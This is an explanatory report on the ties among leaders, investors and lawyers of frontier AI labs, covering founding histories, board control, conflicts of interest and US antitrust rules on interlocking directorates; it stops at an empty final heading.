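# Social and professional ties among AI industry executives, investors and lawyers

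## What counts as a tie, and how many firms are there to connect?

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers or labs, make the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many of their executives, investors and lawyers have worked at the same firms, backed the same startups or sat on the same boards. A tie is a documented link between two people or two firms through work, ownership, a board seat, legal service, family or friendship. Ties are ordinary in a young industry, where few people have the relevant experience and most of them got it in the same places. They attract attention in AI because so few firms compete at the top, and because the public relies heavily on those firms' own boards to supervise a risky technology. Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing includes warnings about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's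 dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

### The developers and who controls them

Five companies make up the main group in late 2026. Control here means the power to choose the board.

- OpenAI, maker of ChatGPT: a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.
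- Anthropic, maker of Claude: a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, and a single share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of other votes from the time of the listing, under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).
- Google DeepMind, maker of Gemini: it belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes, as Alphabet (2026) told its shareholders.
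- Meta, owner of Facebook: its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds 60.8% of the votes, according to Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the document that a listed company sends to shareholders before its annual meeting.
- SpaceXAI, maker of Grok: this is the former xAI, which Elon Musk folded into his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and renamed in July, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake*. Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes shortly before it went public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

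SpaceX listed on June 12, 2026 and raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) leaves Musk's share of the vote after the sale blank, but in it the company told investors that he would still decide shareholder votes and board elections.

Among these companies, owning a large stake often brings little control. After OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation held 26%, but only the Foundation appoints directors. Lichtenberg reported that Amazon and Google own Anthropic shares that carry almost no votes. Google is therefore a part-owner of a company that competes with its own AI division.

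The group is even smaller if one counts the people who control the firms. One person has a majority of the votes at Meta and another at SpaceX. At Alphabet, Page and Brin together hold more than half the votes, though neither does alone. Control rests with larger bodies only at OpenAI and Anthropic. A friendship between two of the people in control could plausibly matter more than a long list of shared minor shareholders.

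### Who does what in and around a company

The directors, who make up a company's board, hire and dismiss the chief executive, approve the largest decisions and oversee risk, but they do not run the business. Meta's board, for example, met eight times in 2025. Officers, such as the chief executive and the finance chief, manage the company day to day and supply most of the information that directors see. This is one reason Alphabet lets its board and each committee hire their own lawyers and consultants at the company's expense, without management's consent.

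Shareholders normally elect the directors who supervise management, so a person with most of the votes chooses them. That person may also be the chief executive. Nasdaq calls a company like this a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule that most directors be independent. Meta has an independent majority anyway, according to its board. SpaceX told investors that it intended to use exemptions for controlled companies.

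Venture capital partners raise money from pension funds, universities and wealthy families, pool it in a fund, buy stakes in young companies and keep part of any profit. In return for a large investment, they often ask for a board seat, a board observer (who attends meetings and reads the papers but has no vote), or information rights, which are contractual rights to see the company's financial or strategic information. One partner may follow a dozen companies at once. Marc Andreessen sits on Meta's board and is a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owned part of WaveForms AI when Meta bought the startup in 2025. Meta's board considered the purchase and concluded that it did not interfere with Andreessen's judgment as a director.

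A general counsel is a company's chief lawyer and usually one of its officers, who advises management and the board. The general counsel's legal department typically chooses the outside law firms, which have many clients and are hired for lawsuits, mergers and share sales. The cover of Anthropic's listing document names lawyers from two such firms, Wilson Sonsini and Freshfields, along with lawyers on Anthropic's staff.

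Directors and officers owe their company a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act carefully and loyally on its behalf. Care means informing themselves and paying attention before deciding. Loyalty means putting the company's interests ahead of their own and those of a friend, an employer or another company. Judges seldom second-guess directors who took care and had no personal stake, so a director with a tie can lose that deference in court.

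A director owes a duty of loyalty to each company separately, so serving on two boards can create a conflict. For example, a director might learn at one firm about a product that will hurt the other. Loyalty to the other firm would favor warning it, but doing so would breach the director's duty to the first. The usual remedy is recusal, which means the director leaves the room and does not vote. A venture partner on a board also owes duties to the fund's investors, who may own part of a competitor.

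Directors of Anthropic and OpenAI Group have a wider duty because both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh more than profit. Anthropic's directors have to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Because the directors must balance all three, an outsider will find it harder to tell whether a director has favored a friend or simply weighed them differently.

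### Kinds of tie

Past employment is the most common tie and often the weakest legally. Former employees must still keep the old employer's secrets but have few other obligations to it. They also keep acquaintances, habits of thought and sometimes shares. Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems follow human intentions. He later became an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and has now joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

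Friendship and family ties can be much stronger, and they leave fewer records. Alphabet's policy on related-party transactions (deals between a company and its insiders, their relatives or their businesses) covers directors, executive officers, large shareholders, their immediate families and anyone who shares their household, but does not list friends. A friendship normally enters the public record only when somebody sues or testifies, or when one of the friends talks about it.

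A board seat is the most formal tie, since it comes with a vote, access to confidential papers and a fiduciary duty. US law generally bars a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies.

Shared investors range from very active to nearly passive. A venture partner with a board seat may speak to the chief executive every week. By contrast, the asset manager BlackRock owned 7.2% of Meta's ordinary voting shares and 6.1% of Alphabet's, according to ownership reports from February 2024. Because the founders' shares carry ten votes each, those stakes gave it under 3% of the vote at each company. Such shared holdings will probably become more common as more labs go public. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* included a prediction that most institutional investors would in effect buy the whole field.

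Unlike a shared investor, a shared lawyer can connect two firms without owning a stake in either. Lawyers may still see merger plans, internal investigations and the terms of major contracts, but professional rules require them to keep each client's secrets from the others.

Two rivals can also be connected without having any people in common. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios, so each has a strong interest in the other's financial health, even though their models compete for the same customers.

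### Drawing the map

Researchers map ties with a table that lists people down the side and firms across the top, marking who serves at which firm.

| Person | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | yes | yes | no |
| P2 | no | yes | yes |
| P3 | yes | no | no |

The tie between two firms is the number of people who serve both. Suppose P1 serves firms A and B, P2 serves B and C, and P3 serves only A. A and C share nobody but are two steps apart through B, so looking only for shared people would not reveal their connection. P3 adds no connection, however important P3 may be at A.

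The two-step route is only a possibility. For news of A's plans to reach C, P1 would have to reveal them at B and P2 would then have to pass them on, and each would probably be breaking a duty. If P1 left A years before P2 arrived at B, the route may never have existed. A controlling shareholder and a one-time summer intern also look alike in the drawing unless the mapmaker gives the lines different weights.

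Results depend heavily on which ties a study counts. The covers of Anthropic's and SpaceX's 2026 listing documents have no outside law firm in common. SpaceX's names Gibson Dunn and Davis Polk, and neither is on Anthropic's. But both covers list Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley as banks selling the shares, so a map based on those two pages would connect the companies only if it counted banks as well as law firms.

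The number of firms also matters. Five firms form ten pairs (n firms form n(n−1)/2), so an investor with stakes in three of the five connects three pairs, or 30% of the total. Fifty firms form 1,225 pairs, and the same investor would connect about 0.24% of them.

### Four ways a tie could do harm

Antitrust law addresses the harm of weaker competition. Someone with a stake in two rivals gains less when one takes customers from the other, and may push less hard for lower prices or faster work. This can happen without any understanding between the firms. When firms do reach one, five can keep to it more easily than fifty, because each can watch the others and few outsiders are ready to undercut them.

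Leaked information is a separate issue because it can make competition stronger or weaker. A director or investor may know when a model will ship, what it cost to train or which supplier is running late. With only five labs, a leak about one reveals information about a large part of the field. Even if someone carefully says only "another company we work with", the listener can narrow it down to four labs.

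Ties inside a single company can weaken oversight of its leaders, and a map of links between firms would miss them. A director who owes their fortune to the chief executive, or is an old friend, may ask fewer questions. The small number of labs makes this worse because fewer people understand the work and have no history with the company. Christiano's appointment shows the resulting tradeoff. The OpenAI Foundation describes him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and he will be a non-voting observer on the operating company's board. In his government post, he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all evaluations of AI models. The recusal deals with the conflict of interest but removes an experienced person from the government's testing.

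The last harm is uniform judgment, which can happen without anyone being disloyal. People who trained together and take advice from the same investors and lawyers may make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose each of five labs has a one in five chance of misjudging some danger. If they judge independently, all five get it wrong about once in 3,125 cases. If four of them in effect share one judgment and the fifth judges independently, all five get it wrong about once in 25 cases. The numbers are invented, but they show why a few firms that think alike give much less protection than the number of firms suggests.

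### What the evidence can bear

Court findings rank highest as evidence because a judge or jury has heard both sides and tested the facts. However, they cover only what the case required, and an early ruling may rest on unproven allegations. Sworn testimony ranks next because witnesses risk prosecution if they lie and usually face questions from the other side. But witnesses can forget, and many have an interest in the outcome.

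Company filings with regulators rank third overall, although they are often the best source for share counts and board seats. Companies are legally liable for material misstatements in them, but they also draft the text and decide much of what goes in. In June 2026 the shareholder group SOC Investment Group complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, that SpaceX's listing documents did not mention the departure of xAI co-founders after the merger, Bloomberg Government reported. Company web pages and announcements carry less legal risk than filings, and they go out of date. OpenAI's account of its structure lists the directors as of October 2025, but the OpenAI Foundation has since added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to both boards.

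Press reporting comes last. It is sometimes the only way to learn about a private relationship, and its quality varies with its sourcing, which ranges from documents anyone can check to a single anonymous source.

Evidence of a tie, however strong, is not evidence of influence. Showing influence would also require evidence that the person had access to a decision, had a reason to sway it, and did something that changed the result. Similar decisions at two connected labs may mean only that both faced the same facts. Robert Kimmitt, a Meta director, is senior counsel at WilmerHale, a law firm that does legal work for Meta. According to Meta, he is not a partner, receives no pay that derives from Meta's fees, has no say in choosing Meta's lawyers, and is kept out of the firm's work for Meta, which brought in less than 4% of WilmerHale's revenue in 2025. Those details make improper influence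 much less likely, but they come from Meta, whose board had to decide whether its own colleague was independent, and 4% of a large firm's revenue can still be a lot of money.

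## How did the leaders and early investors come to know one another?

Many of the people who founded or first funded today's AI labs met through PayPal, the online payments company, or Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and coaches early-stage startups. OpenAI named six individual donors when it announced its launch in December 2015. Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman had all worked at PayPal. Sam Altman ran Y Combinator, and Jessica Livingston had co-founded it. Greg Brockman came from Stripe, a payments startup that Y Combinator had backed.

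### PayPal and the first money in DeepMind

PayPal grew out of a merger in 2000 between Musk's online bank, X.com, and a startup that Thiel had co-founded. Hoffman was a senior executive at PayPal. Within months of the merger, the board replaced Musk with Thiel as chief executive. eBay bought the company in 2002 for about $1.5 billion, which gave the former colleagues money to invest. They often invested in one another's companies or passed deals along. Hoffman introduced Thiel to Mark Zuckerberg in 2004, and Thiel became Facebook's first outside investor and stayed on its board until 2022. In 2008 Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, invested in Musk's SpaceX after the company had failed three times to reach orbit.

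Founders Fund was also an early backer of DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. Musk bought shares too, and said in 2014 that he had done so mainly to follow how AI was developing. Google, then run by Musk's friend Larry Page, bought DeepMind in January 2014.

Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in 2023 that he and Page had been close friends, that he used to stay at Page's house and talk about AI safety late into the night, and that OpenAI exists because he thought Page was not taking the danger seriously enough. This is only Musk's account of private conversations, given years later, but his emails from the time do show his fear of DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote to Brockman that the lab was causing him "extreme mental stress".

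### Y Combinator and the founding of OpenAI

Altman was in Y Combinator's first class of startups in 2005 and became its president in 2014. In May 2015 he emailed Musk to ask whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", saying it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. The Verge (2024) reported that the project was at first called YC AI and was part of Y Combinator's nonprofit research arm, and that Altman used the firm's network to find researchers and money.

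That June, Altman proposed that five people govern the lab: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They would decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world" when the answer was not obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all." The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* lists the exchange among the trial exhibits. The board was never formed, but it would have given a group of wealthy acquaintances the final say over a technology that Altman expected to affect everyone.

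Besides contacts through Y Combinator, Altman offered OpenAI a spare building and the firm's lawyers and shares. Brockman told Musk that by February 2016 the founding researchers were getting $275,000 a year plus 0.25% of Y Combinator's stock. Musk had objected the previous November that the lab should be independent and that paying its staff in Y Combinator stock muddied their incentives, although he was willing to let them take SpaceX stock. His own early gifts went through a Y Combinator nonprofit because OpenAI was not yet ready to receive them. In July 2016 he was still worried that Altman's firm was running the lab as an extension of itself. Musk was also personally liable for the office rent, and had told his money manager, Jared Birchall, that he therefore did not want Altman's name on the lease.

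### What the founders' emails show about money, hiring and control

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and others made most of these messages public. They date from the time of the events, which makes them better evidence than later recollections. But the lawyers on each side chose exhibits to help their case, some passages remain blacked out, and the founders decided many things by phone or in person.

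The founders' friends and backers pledged far more than they gave. Musk urged Altman and Brockman to announce a $1 billion commitment and offered to cover whatever others did not. OpenAI later said that Musk gave the nonprofit less than $45 million and others gave more than $90 million, according to Fortune (2024), which would make Musk's share less than a third. Musk told Altman in 2022 that he had provided almost all of the earliest funding, and in 2023 he said he had donated about $100 million. By the time of the trial, the figure was $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

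Personal connections also helped OpenAI get equipment. In April 2016 Musk asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, whether OpenAI could buy an early unit of a new supercomputer, and Huang promised it one of the first. Later that year OpenAI had to choose between Amazon and Microsoft for cloud computing. Musk slightly preferred Microsoft because he thought better of its chief executive, Satya Nadella, than of Amazon's Jeff Bezos. Altman also had business reasons to prefer Microsoft, since Amazon had become difficult over terms and he considered its service technically weaker. Musk's opinion of the two men probably only reinforced a choice OpenAI would have made anyway.

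OpenAI's leaders were personally involved in hiring from the start. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone joining, and Musk offered to call anyone who wavered. The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 and asked each member to personally promise to ignore all counteroffers. Eighteen months later Musk hired Andrej Karpathy, one of the founding researchers, away from OpenAI to run computer vision at Tesla, and wrote that "The OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me". In October 2017 he told a co-founder of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, to feel free to recruit at OpenAI. Musk was on OpenAI's board when he sent both messages.

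In the summer of 2017 the founders discussed creating a for-profit company to raise more money, and they bargained hardest over control. One draft gave Musk 51.2% of the shares and gave Altman, Brockman and the scientist Ilya Sutskever about 11% each. Musk wanted to appoint four directors, with the others appointing three. He said that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly. During the talks, Birchall withheld Musk's usual quarterly donation of $5 million, with Musk's approval.

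On September 20, 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman with objections they had kept to themselves because, they said, "we were afraid of harming the relationship". They feared that the proposed structure could give Musk absolute control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outdoes people at most work. They also told Altman they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk answered within minutes that he would stop funding the lab until they committed to staying. Altman replied the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. He eventually became chief executive, a job Musk had also wanted, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*.

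The September letter is unusually direct evidence that a valued relationship can delay criticism, though the delay can be short. The two men voiced their criticism before signing anything, and the deal collapsed.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 after arguing that the lab could not compete with Google unless it expanded dramatically, and that attaching it to Tesla was the only real hope. Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and advised OpenAI, asked him whether she should stay "close and friendly" to the lab "to keep info flowing". Musk said yes, and that he would try to move three or four of its people to Tesla. Altman knew whom Zilis worked for and had discussed with her what would happen if she joined the board and then had a conflict, so the exchange looks less like a plan to use a friendship as a source of intelligence than it would alone. He was also sending Musk information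 himself, including the terms of OpenAI's first for-profit fundraising in August 2018. Zilis expected most of that money to come from Hoffman, who later sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft.

### A disclosed example: the 2017 Open Philanthropy grant

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, largely fund. In March 2017 it recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid at $10 million a year for three years. Each payment equaled about 30% of the roughly $33 million in revenue on OpenAI's 2017 tax return.

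Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) sets out the terms of its partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI had first asked about funds for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this proposal. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee the lab's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for more research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. Open Philanthropy received no shares and expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money.

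According to a disclosure near the end of the page, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

Karnofsky would therefore be supervising an organization that employed two of his housemates, one of them his future brother-in-law. The judgment behind the grant was also not fully independent of OpenAI. Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two labs that best fitted its criteria. It said it based this largely on the views of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI, but did not say whether those two had advised on this decision. OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before it was published.

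One reasonable defense of these ties is that few people worked on AI safety in 2017, so a funder who took the subject seriously was bound to know many of them. Open Philanthropy argued publicly that existing relationships would help the two organizations communicate. A director who had never met the researchers would have been more independent but might have understood less of their work.

It is unclear what Karnofsky's board seat achieved. He later described it as a way to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage. In September 2017 Zilis told Musk that, according to Altman, Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman had mentioned $100 million, but nothing was firm. If the message was accurate, Karnofsky was doing what the grant had put him on the board to do. But Musk heard it third-hand, and OpenAI created a for-profit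 arm in 2019 while Karnofsky was still on the board. He left in 2021, the year the Amodeis launched Anthropic.

| Person | March 2017 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Head of Open Philanthropy, joining OpenAI's board | Works at Anthropic; married to Daniela Amodei |
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI researcher and Open Philanthropy adviser | Chief executive of Anthropic |
| Daniela Amodei | Engaged to Karnofsky | Co-founder of Anthropic |
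| Paul Christiano | OpenAI researcher and Open Philanthropy adviser | Director of the OpenAI Foundation |

Outsiders can study this case only because the disclosure is still available. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such notes and removed most of the old ones from its website, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. It said that some had needlessly invaded the privacy of staff and grantees, and that its decision-makers still consider relationships before approving a grant. The privacy concern is fair, but outsiders can no longer tell whether the OpenAI grant was unusual or typical.

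### The labs that came out of OpenAI and DeepMind

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in late 2020 with several colleagues to found Anthropic, promising to put safety first. Many OpenAI employees took the move as a rebuke to Altman, according to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah, *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026). Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, now runs Thinking Machines Lab. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, went first to Anthropic and then to Murati's company.

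DeepMind alumni also started other AI companies. Suleyman co-founded Inflection AI with Hoffman in 2022 and moved to Microsoft two years later. Arthur Mensch left DeepMind and co-founded the French developer Mistral in 2023.

People who leave a lab take habits and beliefs with them, including beliefs about what went wrong there. Anthropic's founders had worked under OpenAI's nonprofit board, and they set up their own company differently, with a trust that elects most of its board. A shared past can therefore lead people to build different institutions, which is some evidence against the idea that alumni of the same lab will all make the same mistakes.

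### Private group chats

Investors and executives also talk in private group chats on WhatsApp and Signal. The fullest account is *The group chats that changed America* (Smith, 2025), which draws on conversations with about 20 participants. In the spring of 2020 Sriram Krishnan, who later became a partner at Andreessen Horowitz and then a White House adviser on AI, started a WhatsApp group for about a dozen prominent people in Silicon Valley. Within a year he had set up dozens more, including some on AI. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz and a Meta director, was exceptionally active in many of them.

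One Signal group, called Chatham House, had about 300 members. They included Andreessen, who mostly read rather than posted, and the economist Larry Summers, then a director of OpenAI, so directors of two competing labs shared a private forum. Smith reported no discussion of either lab's business there, and the group's size made it a poor place to share confidential information.

Smith called the chats the most important place where much of the technology industry turned toward Donald Trump. The evidence comes mostly from members' memories, because messages in some groups disappeared after as little as 30 seconds, and most of the members Smith interviewed either had no screenshots or would not share them. Their accounts also conflict. Richard Hanania, a writer who set up one group at Andreessen's request, said that Andreessen had become more radical and that the chat had become a "vehicle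 for groupthink", but a friend of Andreessen's told Smith that Hanania was the one who had changed.

Even a complete transcript would not show whether the chats changed members' opinions. Members also read the same posts and had similar complaints about their employees and the press, so they might have reached the same opinions anyway. The clearest sign that the chats affected business is from 2023, when worry about Silicon Valley Bank spread through WhatsApp groups and soon became a run on the bank. There is no comparable public evidence about AI prices, hiring or model releases.

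### Does a shared past lead to cooperation or rivalry?

By 2026 several of OpenAI's founders and early leaders were opponents in court or in the market. Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, claiming they had betrayed the lab's nonprofit purpose. In May 2026 an advisory jury took only two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the claims, OPB reported. The jurors did not decide whether Musk was right about the nonprofit, according to Fortune (2026). Altman and other co-founders said Musk had known of the plans all along, and Musk promised to appeal, according to PBS.

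Former colleagues also became witnesses in the case. Murati testified that Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to bypass an internal safety board, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026). The jury decided the case on timing, so it made no finding about that conversation.

The companies also fight over staff. Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through a former xAI engineer. A federal judge dismissed the case on June 15, 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced the engineer to take anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). PYMNTS's *Musk and Altman Sling Scam Accusations Following Apple Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Altman and Musk traded accusations online a month later,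 after Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets. Musk's renamed company, SpaceXAI, has since settled with Apple in an antitrust case but is still pursuing its claims against OpenAI, according to Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*.

Altman and Amodei have fought mostly in public statements. In February 2026 Altman called Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements "deceptive" about OpenAI's plans, and in March Amodei accused Altman of exploiting Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. At a summit in India, the two stood side by side but refused to join hands when the prime minister asked everyone on stage to. Both companies declined to discuss the rivalry with Reuters.

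The evidence on whether a shared past breeds rivalry is skewed toward conflict, because lawsuits force people to hand over years of messages, while executives who get along leave almost nothing for outsiders to read. There is also no good comparison group, since nearly everyone at the top of the industry has worked with a competitor. And rivals can quarrel without having shared an employer, as Musk and Bezos have in the space business.

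The evidence suggests that acquaintance strongly influenced who got money, jobs and board seats when a lab was new and had little else to offer. It did much less to keep people together once they disagreed about who should be in charge, as happened at PayPal in 2000 and at OpenAI in 2017. Some still dealt with each other after a split. Thiel's fund backed SpaceX eight years after Thiel took Musk's job at PayPal. Altman asked Musk for advice about a Microsoft investment in October 2020, more than two years after Musk left OpenAI's board, and in 2022 he asked Zilis how to answer an angry text from Musk.

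Feuds like these are mildly reassuring for competition, because people who distrust each other will find it harder to keep a secret agreement. But they may be harmful for safety. In November 2022 Altman heard rumors that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told employees to get one ready as fast as they could, four people familiar with the matter told Reuters. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. OpenAI already had similar projects under way and had at one point considered a launch in March 2023, so on this account the rumor brought the release forward by about four months. Anthropic had trained its own chatbot early in 2022 and later said it had held it back to do safety research.

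## May one person or one investment firm sit on rival boards?

A person who sits on the boards of two rival labs owes loyalty to both, so they can't compete as freely as former colleagues who now run rival labs. US law has generally banned this arrangement, called an interlocking directorate, since 1914. The law is less settled when two partners of the same investment firm sit on rival boards. The Justice Department is now investigating one of the largest venture firms over an arrangement of that kind.

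### What Section 8 forbids

The ban is in Section 8 of the Clayton Act. Congress passed it after two investigations found that shared directors linked banks, manufacturers and railroads. *Anticompetitive Directors* (Miles, Lemley and Van Loo, 2025) traces the problem to the years after courts broke up some big monopolies. A few large companies often took a monopoly's place and put directors on one another's boards, which made it easier to share information and avoid competing.

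The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* currently bars anyone from being a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. Among officers, the ban covers only those whom the board elects or chooses, so it would normally apply to a chief executive but not to a head of research whom the chief executive appointed. Banks are exempt, and so is an investor who owns shares in both companies but has no seat on either board.

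Two corporations are competitors under Section 8 if an agreement between them to stop competing would break antitrust law. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both sell AI models to businesses. An agreement to divide those customers would almost certainly be illegal, so one person could not serve on both boards. A federal court held in 1966 that Section 8 does not apply to companies that do not compete now but might later. It also does not apply to a company and its supplier, unless they compete too.

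The question is harder when a company has a parent, as Google DeepMind does in Alphabet. In 1978 the federal appeals court in New York declined to adopt a general rule against parent companies sharing directors when their subsidiaries compete. In 1981 the federal appeals court that covers California held that the answer depends on how much control the parent has over the subsidiary's business. The Supreme Court later reversed that decision on other grounds, so a lab's lawyers could argue either side.

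The rule also applies only if each company's net worth exceeds a threshold adjusted every year by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. The 2026 threshold is $54,402,000, which a lab that has raised billions of dollars will probably exceed.

Even large companies may share a director if they compete only a little. A company's "competitive sales" are its revenue in its last financial year from products that compete with the other company's. A shared director is lawful if either company's competitive sales are below $5,440,200, or below 2% of its total sales. It is also lawful if each company's competitive sales are below 4% of its total sales. The table applies these rules to invented companies.

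| A's total sales | A's competitive sales | B's total sales | B's competitive sales | May they share a director? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $3 billion (1.5%) | $10 billion | $10 billion (100%) | Yes, because A is below 2% |
| $200 billion | $6 billion (3%) | $10 billion | $300 million (3%) | Yes, because both are below 4% |
| $200 billion | $6 billion (3%) | $60 million | $4 million (6.7%) | Yes, because B is below $5,440,200 |
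| $200 billion | $6 billion (3%) | $10 billion | $5 billion (50%) | No |

In the top row, all of B's sales compete with A's, yet the two may share a director because A is so large. This could leave a gap in how the rule covers AI companies. Meta and Alphabet earn most of their money from advertising, so sales that compete directly with a specialist lab's could be a small part of their total. A company that gives its models away has even fewer competitive sales.

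Companies can also become rivals after a director has joined. If the director was eligible when appointed, the ban takes effect one year after the event that created the conflict.

Nobody has to prove that a shared director did any harm, so lawyers call the offense illegal per se. A federal judge wrote in 1953 that Congress wanted to "nip in the bud incipient violations of the antitrust laws". The rule also spares the government from reconstructing what somebody said in two private boardrooms. In 2012 one appeals court suggested in passing that courts should forbid an interlock only if they would also forbid the two companies to merge. Miles and colleagues reply that Congress rejected that standard in 1990. The disagreement probably makes little difference to the top AI labs, since a merger between two of only five leading companies would face a serious challenge.

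### Why the usual remedy is only a resignation

When the FTC believes a company has broken Section 8, it can issue a complaint, hold a hearing at least 30 days later and order the company to remove the director. Few companies let a case get that far, because replacing one director costs much less than a trial. Miles and colleagues found no reported court decision from the past twenty years that applied the ban. Private parties can also sue, but few have, and none has won damages.

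The government has enforced the law intermittently, bringing fewer than 25 cases in the law's first fifty years. It became more active in 2022, when directors resigned from the boards of five companies after the Justice Department raised concerns.

When the director resigns, the violation ends, but the company keeps anything it gained in the meantime. A company that wants a particular person on its board therefore risks little by ignoring the ban, because if the government notices, the company can find another director.

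### Microsoft, OpenAI and the status of observers

In the best-known Section 8 dispute in AI, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI alleged that Reid Hoffman, one of the lab's original donors, sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI between 2017 and 2023, according to Nairametrics. The lawsuit also named Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft executive who was a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board. Gizmodo says she held that role from November 2023 to July 2024, while Nairametrics says she started in December.

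Musk made the claim when he asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order, to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. OpenAI replied that the claim was moot, with nothing left to decide, because Hoffman and Templeton had both left, according to The Star's *US supports Musk argument in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025).

In the *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2025), filed on January 10, 2025, the Justice Department and the FTC told the court how they thought it should interpret the law. They took no position on whether Musk's factual claims were true, as Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns* notes.

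The agencies argued that a resignation "is not sufficient, on its own, to moot a claim", and that former directors may still know a competitor's secrets. The Supreme Court had already held in 1953 that a resignation does not automatically end a Section 8 case, since the defendant may be free to do the same thing again.

They also argued that the ban covers observers because it applies to interlocks "regardless of form", in a passage quoted by the legal blog post *Director Interlocks* (2025). This is harder to reconcile with the statute, which mentions only directors and officers. But an observer, though unable to vote, can leak board discussions almost as easily as a director can. If the ban doesn't cover observers, a company can avoid it by having a rival's executive attend board meetings as an observer instead of a director.

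Some business lawyers were unhappy with the filing. BCLP, a law firm, called it a late push to expand liability, and Bloomberg Government's *Clayton Act Scrutiny’s Rise Calls for Board Interlock Review* (2025) described the closer scrutiny as "potentially troubling" for companies of all sizes. The agencies submitted the filing ten days before Donald Trump took office, and Miles and colleagues were unsure whether the new administration would stand by it.

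There are signs that it has. Both Republican commissioners at the FTC supported the filing, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, became the agency's chair under Trump. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected only to an argument about a different law and called the remaining issues important. The law firm Cadwalader also thought the FTC was unlikely to change its position on interlocks between competitors.

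Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the preliminary injunction in March 2025 without making a final judgment on the board claim. The 2026 verdict, which found that Musk had sued too late, also did not settle whether an observer counts as a director.

Musk's claim had a different weakness for each person. Hoffman was a full director of both companies, but OpenAI's competitive sales may have been small enough for an exemption for much of the time before it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Templeton arrived when the companies were more obviously competing, but had no vote. Microsoft might also have argued that its competitive sales were less than 2% of its total sales.

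### Two partners from the same firm

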